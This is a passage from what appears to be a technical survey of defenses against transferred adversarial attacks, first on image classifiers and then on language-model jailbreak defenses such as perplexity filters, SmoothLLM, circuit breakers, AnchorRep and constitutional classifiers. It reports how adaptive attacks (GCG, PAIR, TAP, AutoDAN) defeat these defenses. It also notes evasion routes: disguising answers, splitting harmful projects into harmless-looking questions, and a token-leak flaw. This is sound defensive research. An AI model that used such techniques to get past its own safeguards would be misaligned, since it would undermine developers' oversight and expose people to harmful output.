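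Those attacks were white-box, whereas the benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests three other cleaning methods against strict transfer. HGD is a network trained to remove perturbations so that the cleaned image produces the same high-level activations as the unperturbed one. NRP is a cleaning network trained without labels. DiffPure adds random noise to the image, then removes it with a diffusion model, a network that can generate pictures by gradually removing noise. The table also includes randomized smoothing, discussed below, and ViT, a transformer with no defense. The perturbation budget is 16/255, and an attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class.

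| Attack | HGD | NRP | DiffPure | Smoothing | ViT, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 5.9% | 42.3% | 8.7% | 26.2% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 17.9% | 58.5% | 13.3% | 27.4% | 14.5% |
| TIM (smoothed gradients) | 25.4% | 56.6% | 32.3% | 32.5% | 15.3% |
| GRA | 73.6% | 75.4% | 41.3% | 43.1% | 46.3% |
| Plain ensemble of four surrogates | 63.0% | 93.8% | 20.6% | 31.4% | 32.2% |
| MBA, the best ensemble attack on HGD | 90.8% | 82.3% | 24.8% | 36.7% | 53.7% |
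| OPS | 98.1% | 92.5% | 88.9% | 69.4% | 90.6% |
| DRA (fine-tuned surrogate) | 93.2% | 86.4% | 75.3% | 85.7% | 75.3% |

HGD is wrong on only 5.9% of images under I-FGSM, so testing it with that attack alone would make it look like an excellent defense. Its error rate rises to 73.6% under GRA, which also uses a single surrogate, and to 90.8% under MBA. In every row but the first, the undefended transformer does better than HGD. The denoiser may still help the classifier behind it, which may be a weaker one, but a user would be safer with a different classifier than with this defense. Even I-FGSM fools NRP more often than it fools any of the undefended targets.

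Adding surrogates helps less against DiffPure than against HGD. Going from one surrogate to four raises the success rate from 13.3% to 20.6% on DiffPure and from 17.9% to 63.0% on HGD. The kind of perturbation matters more on DiffPure than the number of surrogates. TIM blurs the gradient before each step, which makes the perturbation smoother. This hardly helps on ordinary targets such as Inception-v3, which TIM fools 38.9% of the time and MI-FGSM 37.4%. On DiffPure it more than doubles the success rate, probably because adding noise and then denoising removes fine-grained changes but leaves broad ones. OPS gets past DiffPure 88.9% of the time.

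Using more surrogates does help against DiffPure. In the scaling study by Liu and colleagues, which used half the benchmark's budget, increasing the number of ordinary surrogates to 64 raised the success rate of targeted attacks by more than 30 points against DiffPure and more than 70 against HGD.

### What a smoothing certificate promises

Randomized smoothing classifies an image by vote. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image, has the classifier label each one, and returns the most common label. A small perturbation to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new distributions mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much.

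Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter made this precise in 2019. If the winning label has probability $p > 1/2$ under the noise, then no perturbation with a total length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. With $\sigma = 0.5$ on a 0-to-1 pixel scale and $p = 0.99$, the radius $R$ is about $0.5 \times 2.33 = 1.16$. This holds for every attack within that radius, including white-box attacks and ones that nobody has invented yet. No amount of testing could establish as much.

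Each certificate covers one image and guarantees only that its label is stable, so the label may still be wrong. Nobody can compute $p$ exactly, so in practice it is estimated from a sample of noisy copies, and the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability instead of certainty. Most importantly, the guarantee doesn't cover perturbations longer than $R$.

The benchmark's perturbations are much longer. Changing all 150,528 values of a photograph by 16/255 gives a total length of

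$$\tfrac{16}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 24.3$$

which is 21 times the radius in the example. So the 69.4% success of OPS and the 85.7% of DRA don't contradict any certificate of that size. They do show that a certified classifier can be easy to fool with changes that people still see as slight noise.

The smoothed classifier mislabels about 26% of images under the weakest attacks in the benchmark, and it would probably get many of those wrong without an attack. Even if it would get all of them wrong anyway, DRA would still fool it on about 81% of the images it otherwise gets right.

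### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes what the classifier learns instead of hiding its gradients. Aleksander Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a contest between two optimizations:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in [-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]^N} J(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

In adversarial training, the inner step searches for the perturbation of each training image that raises the loss most within the budget. The outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The inner attack is usually PGD, which is I-FGSM from a random starting point. If that attack is weak, the classifier only learns to resist weak attacks, as happened with thermometer encoding.

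Adversarial training was one of the two defenses from ICLR 2018 that did not mask gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not push its accuracy below what its developers had claimed. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of about 8/255. The other defense, a variant that trained partly on adversarial examples from an earlier model, kept 15% at half that budget, close to what its developers had reported.

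Defended classifiers are less accurate on ordinary images. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) compared the most robust models of a given architecture from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, with undefended models. Without an attack, accuracy was 85.3% for the defended models and 96.3% for the undefended ones on CIFAR-10, 68.8% and 81.5% on CIFAR-100, and 63.0% and 80.4% on ImageNet.

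In Wang and colleagues' comparison of gradient-based attacks, success rates against an adversarially trained classifier range only from 39.7% with I-FGSM to 49.7% with GRA. These rates include the classifier's ordinary mistakes, so the narrow range doesn't show that stronger attacks hardly matter. The RobustBench model for ImageNet was wrong on 37% of unaltered photographs. One weak attack in the benchmark scored 38.4%, so the classifier's error rate without any attack is probably no higher than that.

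If it is 38%, nearly all of I-FGSM's successes are ordinary mistakes. The last column below removes them.

| Attack | Reported success | Success on images otherwise classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7% | 3% |
| Plain ensemble of four surrogates | 43.4% | 9% |
| GRA | 49.7% | 19% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 37% |
| DRA | 70.8% | 53% |

The attack's real effect therefore increases roughly sevenfold, though the rate rises only from 40% to 50%. The exact factor depends heavily on the assumed error rate, but the defense clearly weakens under better attacks. It still holds up better than the others. For comparison, OPS fools the undefended ViT 90.6% of the time.

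The adversarially trained classifier makes fewer errors than the undefended ViT only against the strongest attacks, so whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on the attacks one expects. Against MI-FGSM, it is wrong on 40.6% of images and the ViT on 14.5%.

Liu and colleagues found a larger effect from adding surrogates. Using up to 64 raised success on two adversarially trained classifiers by more than 20 percentage points, which they describe as breaking the defense. Their attacks were targeted, so a classifier's ordinary mistakes almost never counted as successes, and the whole gain is real. In the benchmark, by contrast, all but one of the targeted attacks succeeded at most 0.3% of the time on the adversarially trained model, even with twice the budget.

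The exception is OPS, which succeeded 45.2% of the time against the defended model but only 13.0% against the undefended ViT and 27.3% against Inception-v3. The defended model is unlikely to be the easiest of the three to steer toward a chosen class, so the 45.2% may count any wrong class as a success.

The two studies attacked different models and targeted different classes, so the number of surrogates may explain only part of the difference in their results. But four surrogates are clearly too few to judge an adversarially trained classifier by, and a 20-point gain is some way short of breaking it.

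### Ensemble adversarial training and diverse ensembles

A classifier that trains on attacks against itself can learn to distort its own gradients, which weakens the attacks, instead of becoming robust. Ensemble adversarial training, which Florian Tramèr and others presented in 2018, prevents this by adding adversarial examples built on other, fixed models to the training set, like those a transfer attacker would send. The classifier can't weaken these examples by changing its own gradients, so it has to learn to label them correctly.

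Another approach is to have several classifiers vote, so that an attack must fool most of them at once. This only helps if their weaknesses differ. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, trained the members of an ensemble to have gradients that point in different directions, by adding a penalty to the usual average loss:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i \;+\; \lambda \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\cos(\nabla_x J_a, \nabla_x J_b)\big)$$

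Here $N$ is the number of members, and the cosine is the same measure of gradient alignment that helps predict transfer between two classifiers. The second term is large if any pair of members has closely aligned gradients, and $\lambda$ sets that term's weight.

The tests used ensembles of five small ResNets on CIFAR-10. The attacker knew the architecture and the training data, and built the attacks on a separate ensemble of five. The table gives the accuracy under the most successful of five attacks.

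| Target ensemble | No attack | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.9% | 8.6% | 3.2% |
| Diverse gradients | 84.0% | 50.0% | 11.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 87.9% | 65.9% | 30.5% |
| Both | 84.7% | 71.3% | 46.3% |

Diverse gradients help a good deal at the smaller perturbation budget (about 8/255) and much less at the larger one. Ensemble adversarial training alone works better than diverse gradients alone and reduces accuracy less. The two combined do best under attack, so each seems to add something the other lacks.

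These results are for transferred attacks only, and a direct attack would probably do better. If the five members' gradients have equal lengths and are all at right angles to each other, an attacker who has the ensemble can move the image along their sum, which has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ with each one. The attack then keeps 45% of its full effect on every member, and white-box attacks are usually stronger than they need to be.

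Three of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke were ensembles. One trained each member on a different two-way split of the classes, and its accuracy under attack fell from a reported 57% to under 5%. Another combined networks that store numbers at different levels of precision, and its accuracy fell to 1.5%.

The third defense encouraged its members to disagree about the wrong classes, and its developers had reported 48.4% accuracy at a small perturbation budget of 0.01. Tripling the attack's step size cut this to 26%. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 50 cut it to 20%, and 250 steps cut it to 10%. Three attempts per image brought it to 7%, and a different kind of attack, repeated a few times, succeeded on the remaining images. Several of the developers' many attacks were nearly identical and had stopped too early.

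Later diverse ensembles added adversarial training. Sitawarin and colleagues tested two of them against transferred attacks. On CIFAR-10, the better one, TRS, kept 66.7% accuracy, slightly less than the 68.8% of a single adversarially trained model. On CIFAR-100, TRS kept 39.1%, compared with 32.8% for the single model.

### Training against public surrogates

Sitawarin and colleagues argue that defending against an attacker who has the weights is too hard and often unnecessary. A company can keep its weights secret and limit suspicious queries, but it can't prevent someone from downloading a public classifier, attacking that, and sending the resulting images to the company's classifier. Their method, PubDef, defends only against this attacker. It resembles ensemble adversarial training, except that they choose the surrogate models deliberately.

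They treat the problem as a game in which the attacker picks a surrogate and an attack algorithm, and the defender picks a classifier. With four surrogates and one algorithm, they first trained four classifiers, each against attacks from one surrogate. If the defender picks among these at random with the best possible probabilities, and the attacker responds as well as possible, average accuracy is 73.0%. A single classifier trained against all four surrogates had at least 90.4% accuracy against attacks from each.

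Training against every public model would take too much computation. Sitawarin and colleagues found that how a surrogate was trained mattered more than its architecture. For CIFAR-10, they used one surrogate trained normally, one trained to withstand corrupted images, and two trained with different forms of adversarial training. Leaving out the corruption-trained surrogate lowered accuracy under attack by 31.7 points. Using all 24 public models instead of these four raised accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered accuracy without an attack by about the same amount.

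They then ran 11 attack algorithms on each of the 24 public models, making 264 transferred attacks, and reported accuracy under the most successful one.

| Defense | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, best of 264 attacks | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, best of 264 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

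PubDef loses almost no accuracy on unmodified images and resists these attacks much better than adversarial training does, though it was trained against only three or four of the 264. On CIFAR-10, attacks left out of its training lowered accuracy by just 1.7 points more than those included, and on ImageNet by 7.6 points more. Sitawarin and colleagues take this to suggest that transferred attacks resemble one another more than researchers had assumed. Attacks built on ensembles of four public models did no better than those built on the best single surrogate, but the team tested only three such ensembles and did not test OPS and other newer methods.

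They also reported the best single attack, not the best attack for each image. Their attacker is allowed to submit more than one image, so one who tried several of the 264 attacks could do better than the table suggests.

PubDef fails outside its intended setting. A white-box attack with enough steps reduces its accuracy to 0%. On CIFAR-10, an attack that makes 1,000 queries reduces it to 8.8%. Adding random noise to block such queries raises accuracy under that attack to 79.8% but lowers ordinary accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%. An adversarially trained model with the same noise has 78.9% accuracy under the attack and 85.0% ordinary accuracy, so PubDef loses most of its advantage when it must also resist queries. Sitawarin and colleagues also acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could train a private surrogate and perhaps bypass the defense.

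A transferred attack exposed a weakness in thermometer encoding that a white-box attack had missed. The reverse is true of PubDef, which would score well against hundreds of transferred attacks but break completely under a white-box attack. If developers may have trained a model against public surrogates, testing it with those same surrogates mostly measures how well that training worked. A surrogate the developers have never had access to gives a fairer test.

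## Defenses of language models against transferred attacks

Like PubDef, a defense for a language model can do well against transferred attacks and still fail against an attacker who has the model's weights. The developer of a chatbot also has to decide which answers it shouldn't give before trying to prevent them, a problem that image classifiers mostly avoid because a photograph has a correct label.

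### The Purple Problem

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) separates defining harmful outputs from enforcing that definition. Let $D^*$ be the set of outputs that really are harmful, and $\hat{D}$ the set that the developer's rules or classifier count as harmful. The definition has failed if the model gives a harmful answer outside $\hat{D}$, and enforcement has failed if an attacker gets an answer inside it. A harmless answer inside $\hat{D}$ leads to a needless refusal.

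To study only how well defenses enforce a definition of bad output, one group of researchers counted an output as bad if it contained the word "purple", a definition nobody could dispute. They trained three small open models to avoid the word, using pairs of answers with and without it. All three models then avoided it on all 285 test questions that invited it, but GCG suffixes built on these models reduced the avoidance rate to 3.5% or less.

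Kim and colleagues then added four more defenses, one at a time. They tested each first with suffixes built on the same model without that defense, then with attacks designed to beat it. The table shows the range across the three models in how often they still avoided the word.

| Added defense | Suffixes built without the defense | Attacks designed for the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 100% | 0–9% |
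| Rewording the prompt | 99.6–100% | 10–38% |
| Filter for improbable text | 100% | 0–24% |
| Sample refusals in the prompt | 0–100% | 0–7% |

The middle column is in effect a transfer test with an ideal surrogate, because the surrogate is the target model without its defense. Three of the four defenses pass this test almost perfectly, but all four fail against the adaptive attacks in the last column. Blocking existing suffixes is therefore poor evidence of robustness to new ones. Adaptive attacks have defeated many other published defenses of language models too. The attackers here had full access to the models, so the last column doesn't show what an outsider could do to a hosted model.

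A program can easily enforce the rule by checking the output and discarding any answer that contains "purple". Kim and colleagues applied a similar filter on DecodingTrust, a benchmark that uses an automated tool to score how toxic a model's outputs are. When they used the same tool as the filter, the share of toxic outputs fell to zero for five models that had started between 32% and 92%. The models' scores on a reading-comprehension test didn't change.

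The result is circular by design. The filter and the benchmark share a definition, so the filter can't fail on that benchmark, though the definition may still be wrong. When the classifier from another benchmark, HarmBench, was used as the filter, it rejected 64.3% of one model's answers on the reading test and cut the model's score from 51.7% to 16.8%. A judge's false positives inflate the reported success rate of attacks, and a developer who uses the same judge as a filter blocks harmless answers.

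### Filters for improbable text

GCG suffixes look like noise, so a language model finds them very improbable. A perplexity filter measures this for a prompt of $n$ tokens:

$$\log \mathrm{PPL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A perplexity filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold. If the model gives every token in a prompt a probability of 1/50, the prompt's perplexity is 50. A stricter version of the filter applies the test to each stretch of ten tokens.

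In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested both versions of the filter on suffixes built on Vicuna and Guanaco. Without a filter, these suffixes transferred to Falcon 70% of the time, to MPT 12% and to ChatGLM 4%. The basic filter let through at most 1% of them on any model, and the stricter one let through none.

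The basic filter also rejected an average of 6% of ordinary instructions and the stricter one 9%, with rates ranging from 2% on ChatGLM to 16% on Guanaco. Jain and colleagues considered it unacceptable to turn away so many users, but thought a developer could use the filter to select prompts for further checks.

Jain and colleagues also attacked the filter with full knowledge of it and had little success. Earlier detectors of adversarial images had been beaten, even by attackers who lacked the detectors' weights, so Jain and colleagues wondered whether detection might work better for text, where adversarial inputs are much harder to search for. Within a year, Kim and colleagues developed attacks that cut the filter's success to between 0% and 24%. Its record now looks much like that of the image detectors, at least when the attacker has full access. The filter also does not catch jailbreaks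 in ordinary language, such as the prompt injections that transferred widely in Dziemian and colleagues' competition.

### Rewording and random changes

Another approach is to alter the prompt in the hope of disrupting the suffix while preserving the request. In the simplest version, a second language model paraphrases the prompt. This is similar to using a network to clean an image before it is classified, and the results are similar too. In the Purple Problem, paraphrasing stopped nearly every existing suffix but only 10% to 38% of the attacks designed to defeat it. Jain and colleagues report that paraphrasing works well in most settings but can make the model's answers worse, so they too would reserve it for suspicious prompts.

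SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes several copies of the prompt and changes some characters in each at random. The model answers every copy, and the system follows the majority. Suppose the model refuses each altered copy of a jailbreak with probability $q$, independently of the others. With an odd number $N$ of copies, the majority refuses with probability

$$\sum_{j=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{j}\, q^j (1-q)^{N-j}$$

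One defense randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. If a jailbreak fails on each copy independently with probability $q$, a vote over nine copies blocks it 98% of the time when $q = 0.8$, but only 10% of the time when $q = 0.3$. Voting is therefore worse than using a single changed copy if the jailbreak still works on most copies. The defense should work much better against GCG suffixes than against jailbreaks written by people, because a string of noise tokens may stop working after a few changed characters, while a persuasive story remains persuasive with some typos. It also multiplies the computation needed for each answer, and the random changes can damage harmless prompts.

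SmoothLLM is the counterpart of randomized smoothing for image classifiers, but its guarantee is weaker because it assumes that changing a certain number of characters in the suffix disables it. The guarantee doesn't cover a suffix that still works after that many changes.

### Adversarial training on text and activations

Adversarial training has held up better than any other empirical defense of image classifiers, but it depends on attacks that need little compute. Jain and colleagues note that one to five gradient computations can produce a useful adversarial image, so a developer can generate a new attack for every training image. They estimate that GCG takes 100,000 to a million times as much compute as an image attack.

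Kim and colleagues therefore made only ten suffixes and reused them, adding one at random to half of the training prompts. The trained models resisted ten new suffixes from the same source every time. When Kim and colleagues ran GCG directly on the trained models, the models avoided the word at most 9% of the time. Training did make the attack harder. On one model, the search needed a suffix of 100 tokens and 500 steps before training, and 300 tokens and 2,300 steps afterwards.

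This record is much worse than that of adversarially trained image classifiers, which keep a good part of their accuracy even when the attacker has their weights. The record looks more like PubDef's. Ten suffixes are very few, though, and a search that needs less compute might allow training closer to that used for image classifiers.

Latent adversarial training avoids the search over tokens. During training, the developer perturbs the model's activations, where small gradient steps work as they do on pixels, and trains the model to behave well anyway. These perturbations only need to work on the model being trained, so it doesn't matter that attacks on activations seldom transfer between models, as Gupta and colleagues found. It is less clear whether resisting small changes in activations protects against attacks made through text, which can change activations a great deal. Wertheizer and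 colleagues compared several defenses on transferred suffixes but did not include this one.

### Circuit breakers and garbled answers

Circuit breakers, introduced by Andy Zou and colleagues in 2024, are a training method that pushes a model's activations for harmful content away from their original directions and keeps those for harmless content roughly where they were. If an attack gets past the model's refusal, the model should then produce incoherent text instead of a harmful answer. In principle this works whatever form the attack takes, but if the training also affects harmless content, the model will answer harmless questions with nonsense.

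Wertheizer and colleagues compared their own defense, AnchorRep, with circuit breakers and three related methods. They retrained these four on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, then attacked them with GCG suffixes from other models. To measure side effects on harmless requests, they used 1,320 harmless prompts that sound sensitive and counted the garbled responses.

| Defense | Transferred attacks that worked, Mistral | Garbled answers, Mistral | Change in refusals, Mistral (points) | Garbled answers, Llama 3 |
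|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 34% | 0% | – | 0% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.0% | 22.1% | −2.4 | 77.1% |
| RMU | 33.9% | 0.4% | +0.2 | 0.1% |
| RepBend | 1.9% | 10.0% | +9.9 | 0.1% |
| CRL | 1.8% | 33.6% | +17.6 | 28.4% |
| AnchorRep | 1.0% | 0% | +4.1 | 0% |

Circuit breakers stopped transferred attacks as well as AnchorRep did, but they made Llama 3 garble 77% of its responses. It refused another 17% of the prompts. The undefended model already refused 66% of the same prompts. Many of the garbled responses therefore replaced refusals rather than helpful answers. If no response counts as both garbled and a refusal, the share of prompts that got a usable answer fell from about 34% to about 6%, which is still a serious loss.

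The damage was also concentrated on sensitive-sounding prompts. The model's score on a general conversation test fell by only 0.18 points on a 10-point scale, so a developer who checked only ordinary conversations could easily miss the damage. Counting refusals would be even more misleading, because the refusal rate went down.

Wertheizer and colleagues ran this comparison themselves and tuned AnchorRep more than the other defenses. They developed it over about 300 training runs and chose its settings separately for each model, but mostly trained the other defenses with published recipes. Retraining may not explain all of the garbling, since the public version of circuit breakers for Mistral garbled 83% of the answers. An independent comparison with equal tuning would show how large the difference is.

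### How AnchorRep works

Wertheizer and colleagues designed AnchorRep to stop attacks that transfer from other models. They had found that jailbreaks transfer more between similar models within a family, and reasoned that transferred attacks should work less well on a model whose activations for harmful prompts differ from those of other models. They say that no earlier defense had been designed or evaluated for transfer between models, though Jain and colleagues' filter test did include transferred suffixes.

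The method uses a second model, the anchor, whose weights stay fixed. For Mistral, the anchor is Qwen-1.5-7B. Training adds a small set of adjustable weights to the defended model and minimizes a sum of five terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma\,\mathrm{CKA}(X_d, X_a) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{coherency}} + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} + \delta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$$

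- The first term is the similarity between the defended model's activations $X_d$ and the anchor's activations $X_a$ for the same prompts, in a layer halfway through the network. Lowering it pushes the two models apart.
- The refusal term moves the activations for harmful prompts towards the model's refusal direction.
- The coherency term keeps activations close to their original values, with five times as much weight on harmless prompts as on harmful ones.
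- The KL term keeps the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts close to the original ones.
- The last term trains some models to produce standard refusals.

Training requires 30 harmful prompts but no adversarial examples, and it takes 15 to 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The developer can then merge the new weights into the model, so the defense adds no computation when the model runs.

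### AnchorRep against 2,000 transferred attacks

The main test used GCG suffixes built on 20 open models, with 100 prompts from each. AnchorRep cut the suffixes' success rate on Mistral from 36% to 1.1%. These rates include 100 suffixes built on the undefended Mistral itself, and the success rate of those suffixes fell from 77% to about 2%.

Wertheizer and colleagues also applied the defense to Llama 3, Vicuna, Qwen-1.5-14B and Phi-3, after which at most 1.1% of the transferred attacks worked on any one model. But only about 1% to 3% had worked before, so the defense had little to prevent.

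The attacks seem to have been weak. The suffixes that the team built on undefended Vicuna for this test worked on that model only 5% of the time. In a separate experiment, the team used another implementation of GCG on the same model and succeeded 86% of the time. For Phi-3, the figures were 1% and 54%. The results for these two models therefore provide almost no evidence of how AnchorRep would do against better suffixes, which leaves Mistral as the only real test.

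On a second set of 100 harmful requests, with suffixes from five models, the attack success rate on Mistral fell from 11.8% to 2.0%. The average over all five defended models fell from 5.3% to 2.7%, but the rate on Qwen rose from 5.4% to 6.4%.

It is also doubtful that dissimilarity stops the attacks. Wertheizer and colleagues call the first term, the push away from the anchor, the core of the defense, but when they removed it and kept the other four, none of the transferred attacks they tried on Mistral worked. Refusals of harmless prompts, however, rose by 32 points without the term, compared with 4 points with it. They rose by 76 points when the term had about a quarter of its usual weight, so over-refusal did not fall steadily as the weight increased. The other terms are apparently enough to block these attacks, and the first term mainly helps to limit over-refusal. This weakens the case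 that shared geometry explains transfer, which the correlations had not established either.

AnchorRep garbled no harmless answers in the main tests. It changed the refusal rate for sensitive-sounding prompts by −8 to +6 percentage points, depending on the model. On another set of such prompts, Vicuna's refusals rose from 24% to 36%, while Mistral's fell from 18% to 10%. A developer would have to measure the effect on refusals again for each new model.

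When an attack got past the refusal, the defended model often gave a fluent answer with no usable content, such as a description of an invented device. Wertheizer and colleagues reviewed these responses by hand and did not count them as successes. The review hardly changed the overall success rate on Mistral.

### When the attacker has AnchorRep's weights

Wertheizer and colleagues also built new attacks directly on the defended models, with 100 prompts for each method. PAIR, like TAP, has a language model write and revise jailbreaks, and AutoDAN searches for jailbreaks that read like ordinary text. The embedding attack changes the vectors that represent tokens, so only someone who runs the model can use it.

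| Attack | Mistral, undefended | Mistral, defended | Vicuna, undefended | Vicuna, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 76% | 40% | 86% | 54% |
| Embedding attack | 82% | 40% | 94% | 88% |
| AutoDAN | 76% | 2% | 48% | 10% |
| PAIR | 76% | 66% | 54% | 40% |
| TAP | 58% | 58% | 70% | 56% |

None of the 2,000 transferred attacks worked on the defended Vicuna, but GCG succeeded on 54% of requests when run directly on that model. A tester who saw only the first result would have thought the model almost invulnerable.

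Hiding the weights would not remove all of these weaknesses. PAIR and TAP need only the target's responses, so someone attacking a hosted model could use them. TAP worked on Mistral equally often with and without the defense. Wertheizer and colleagues acknowledge that attacks which rephrase the request may avoid the part of the model that AnchorRep changes. They have not tried an attack built jointly against the defended model and its anchor.

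The closest counterpart for image classifiers is Kariyappa and Qureshi's ensemble, whose members they trained to have different gradients. Both defenses try to make a model less like the ones an attacker can study. Both work well against attacks developed on other models, but making a model different doesn't remove its own weaknesses.

### Why a developer might prefer separate classifiers

The training methods above all change the model that answers the user, so every improvement in safety risks making that model less useful. A developer can instead leave the model alone and have separate classifiers check its inputs and outputs. The developer can then retrain a classifier to block a new kind of content, or adjust its threshold, without changing the main model.

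Classifiers that read a model's answers also make transfer harder. An attacker who builds a suffix on open models optimizes it to prevent a refusal. If the suffix works on a hosted model, the answer is still recognizably harmful, so an output classifier can block it. The attacker has to fool that classifier too, usually without a copy of it. An attacker could train a substitute, as Papernot and colleagues did for a hosted digit classifier, but would need a way to collect the output classifier's decisions without being blocked.

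An attacker can get around an output check by disguising the answer, but this can make the answer worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, using two attacks that disguise both the request and the answer. Claude Opus 4 scored 74% on a difficult science test without an attack, 32% under one attack and 49% under the other. Since the score depended so much on the disguise, an attacker might find one that lowers it even less.

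*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) called output checking a very strong baseline if a good measure of harmful output is available. It also cited critics who expect a sufficiently resourceful attacker to get past any such check. The need for a good measure is the same problem of definition that Kim and colleagues described. A classifier makes enforcement easier, but it can only catch the kinds of harmful output it has learned to recognize.

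### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published the most detailed tests of this approach. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules describing permitted and forbidden content. A language model generated example requests and answers for each rule, and the team added translations, paraphrases and known types of jailbreak. They trained one classifier on inputs and another on outputs. The output classifier scores the answer after every token and cuts it off if the score gets too high.

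Red teamers spent an estimated 4,700 hours attacking the first of the two systems tested, trying to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all ten, even when an answer counted as a success with only half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical for commercial use.

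The second system covered only chemical weapons. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by just 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues ran an automated test with a fixed set of 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the system's training. The guarded model blocked more than 95% of them, while the unguarded model blocked 14%. People did not get thousands of hours to attack this version, so the evidence for its robustness is weaker than for the first system, despite its low refusal rate.

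Cunningham and colleagues brought the two closer together. Their "exchange classifier" reads the answer alongside the request, which makes coded language easier to recognize. To save computation, a cheaper classifier then screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the guarded model's own activations:

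$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. The model already computes its activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier, and the system then combines their two scores. Combining the scores works well partly because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

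The table compares four versions. A jailbreak is serious here if it got more than five of eight questions answered, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Serious jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
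| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and convincing. The new system uses 3.5% of the computation that the earlier classifiers used. If those classifiers added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, as Sharma and colleagues' did, the new system would add less than 1%.

The improvement in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the first system's rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts. If discoveries were independent, they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests.

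In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the refusal rate fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The larger drop they emphasize, from 0.38% to 0.05%, takes its first figure from the earlier study. All these rates are low partly because the classifiers look for a narrow range of content. People who ask legitimate questions about chemistry or biology are more likely to be refused. Sharma and colleagues found a larger increase in refusals on chemistry questions, and the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

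### How far the classifiers' record goes

Neither study tested attacks built on surrogates. Sharma and colleagues' fixed set of jailbreaks comes closest, but a fixed set measures resistance to existing attacks. The human testing is better evidence about new attacks, because participants could see the system's responses and try again. In 1,736 hours, nobody found a jailbreak for the final system that worked on all eight questions. A strict transfer attacker has less information than those participants and would probably do worse.

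Experts outside the paid testing program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version of the classifiers without the probe, using considerable effort and automated tools. In Sharma and colleagues' first test, a flaw in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Rando and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can also split a harmful project into questions that are harmless one at a time. A classifier that judges each exchange separately may not flag any of them.

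Even so, these classifiers have a better record than the detectors that researchers built for images. One likely reason is that an attacker can learn to avoid the signs of tampering that an image detector checks for and still succeed, whereas an output classifier checks for the harmful content the attacker needs. Another is that Anthropic keeps the classifiers' weights secret, while researchers usually tested image detectors against attackers who knew much more. Nobody has published an equally long attack on constitutional classifiers by people who had the weights, so secrecy may explain part of the difference.

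Separate classifiers don't help once a developer releases a model's weights, because users can run the model without the classifiers. Defenses inside the model are harder to remove, but as Jain and colleagues point out, someone who has the weights can fine-tune away the safety training and doesn't need a jailbreak. Protection against transferred attacks therefore matters mainly for models whose weights stay secret, and developers of those models can use both classifiers and training.
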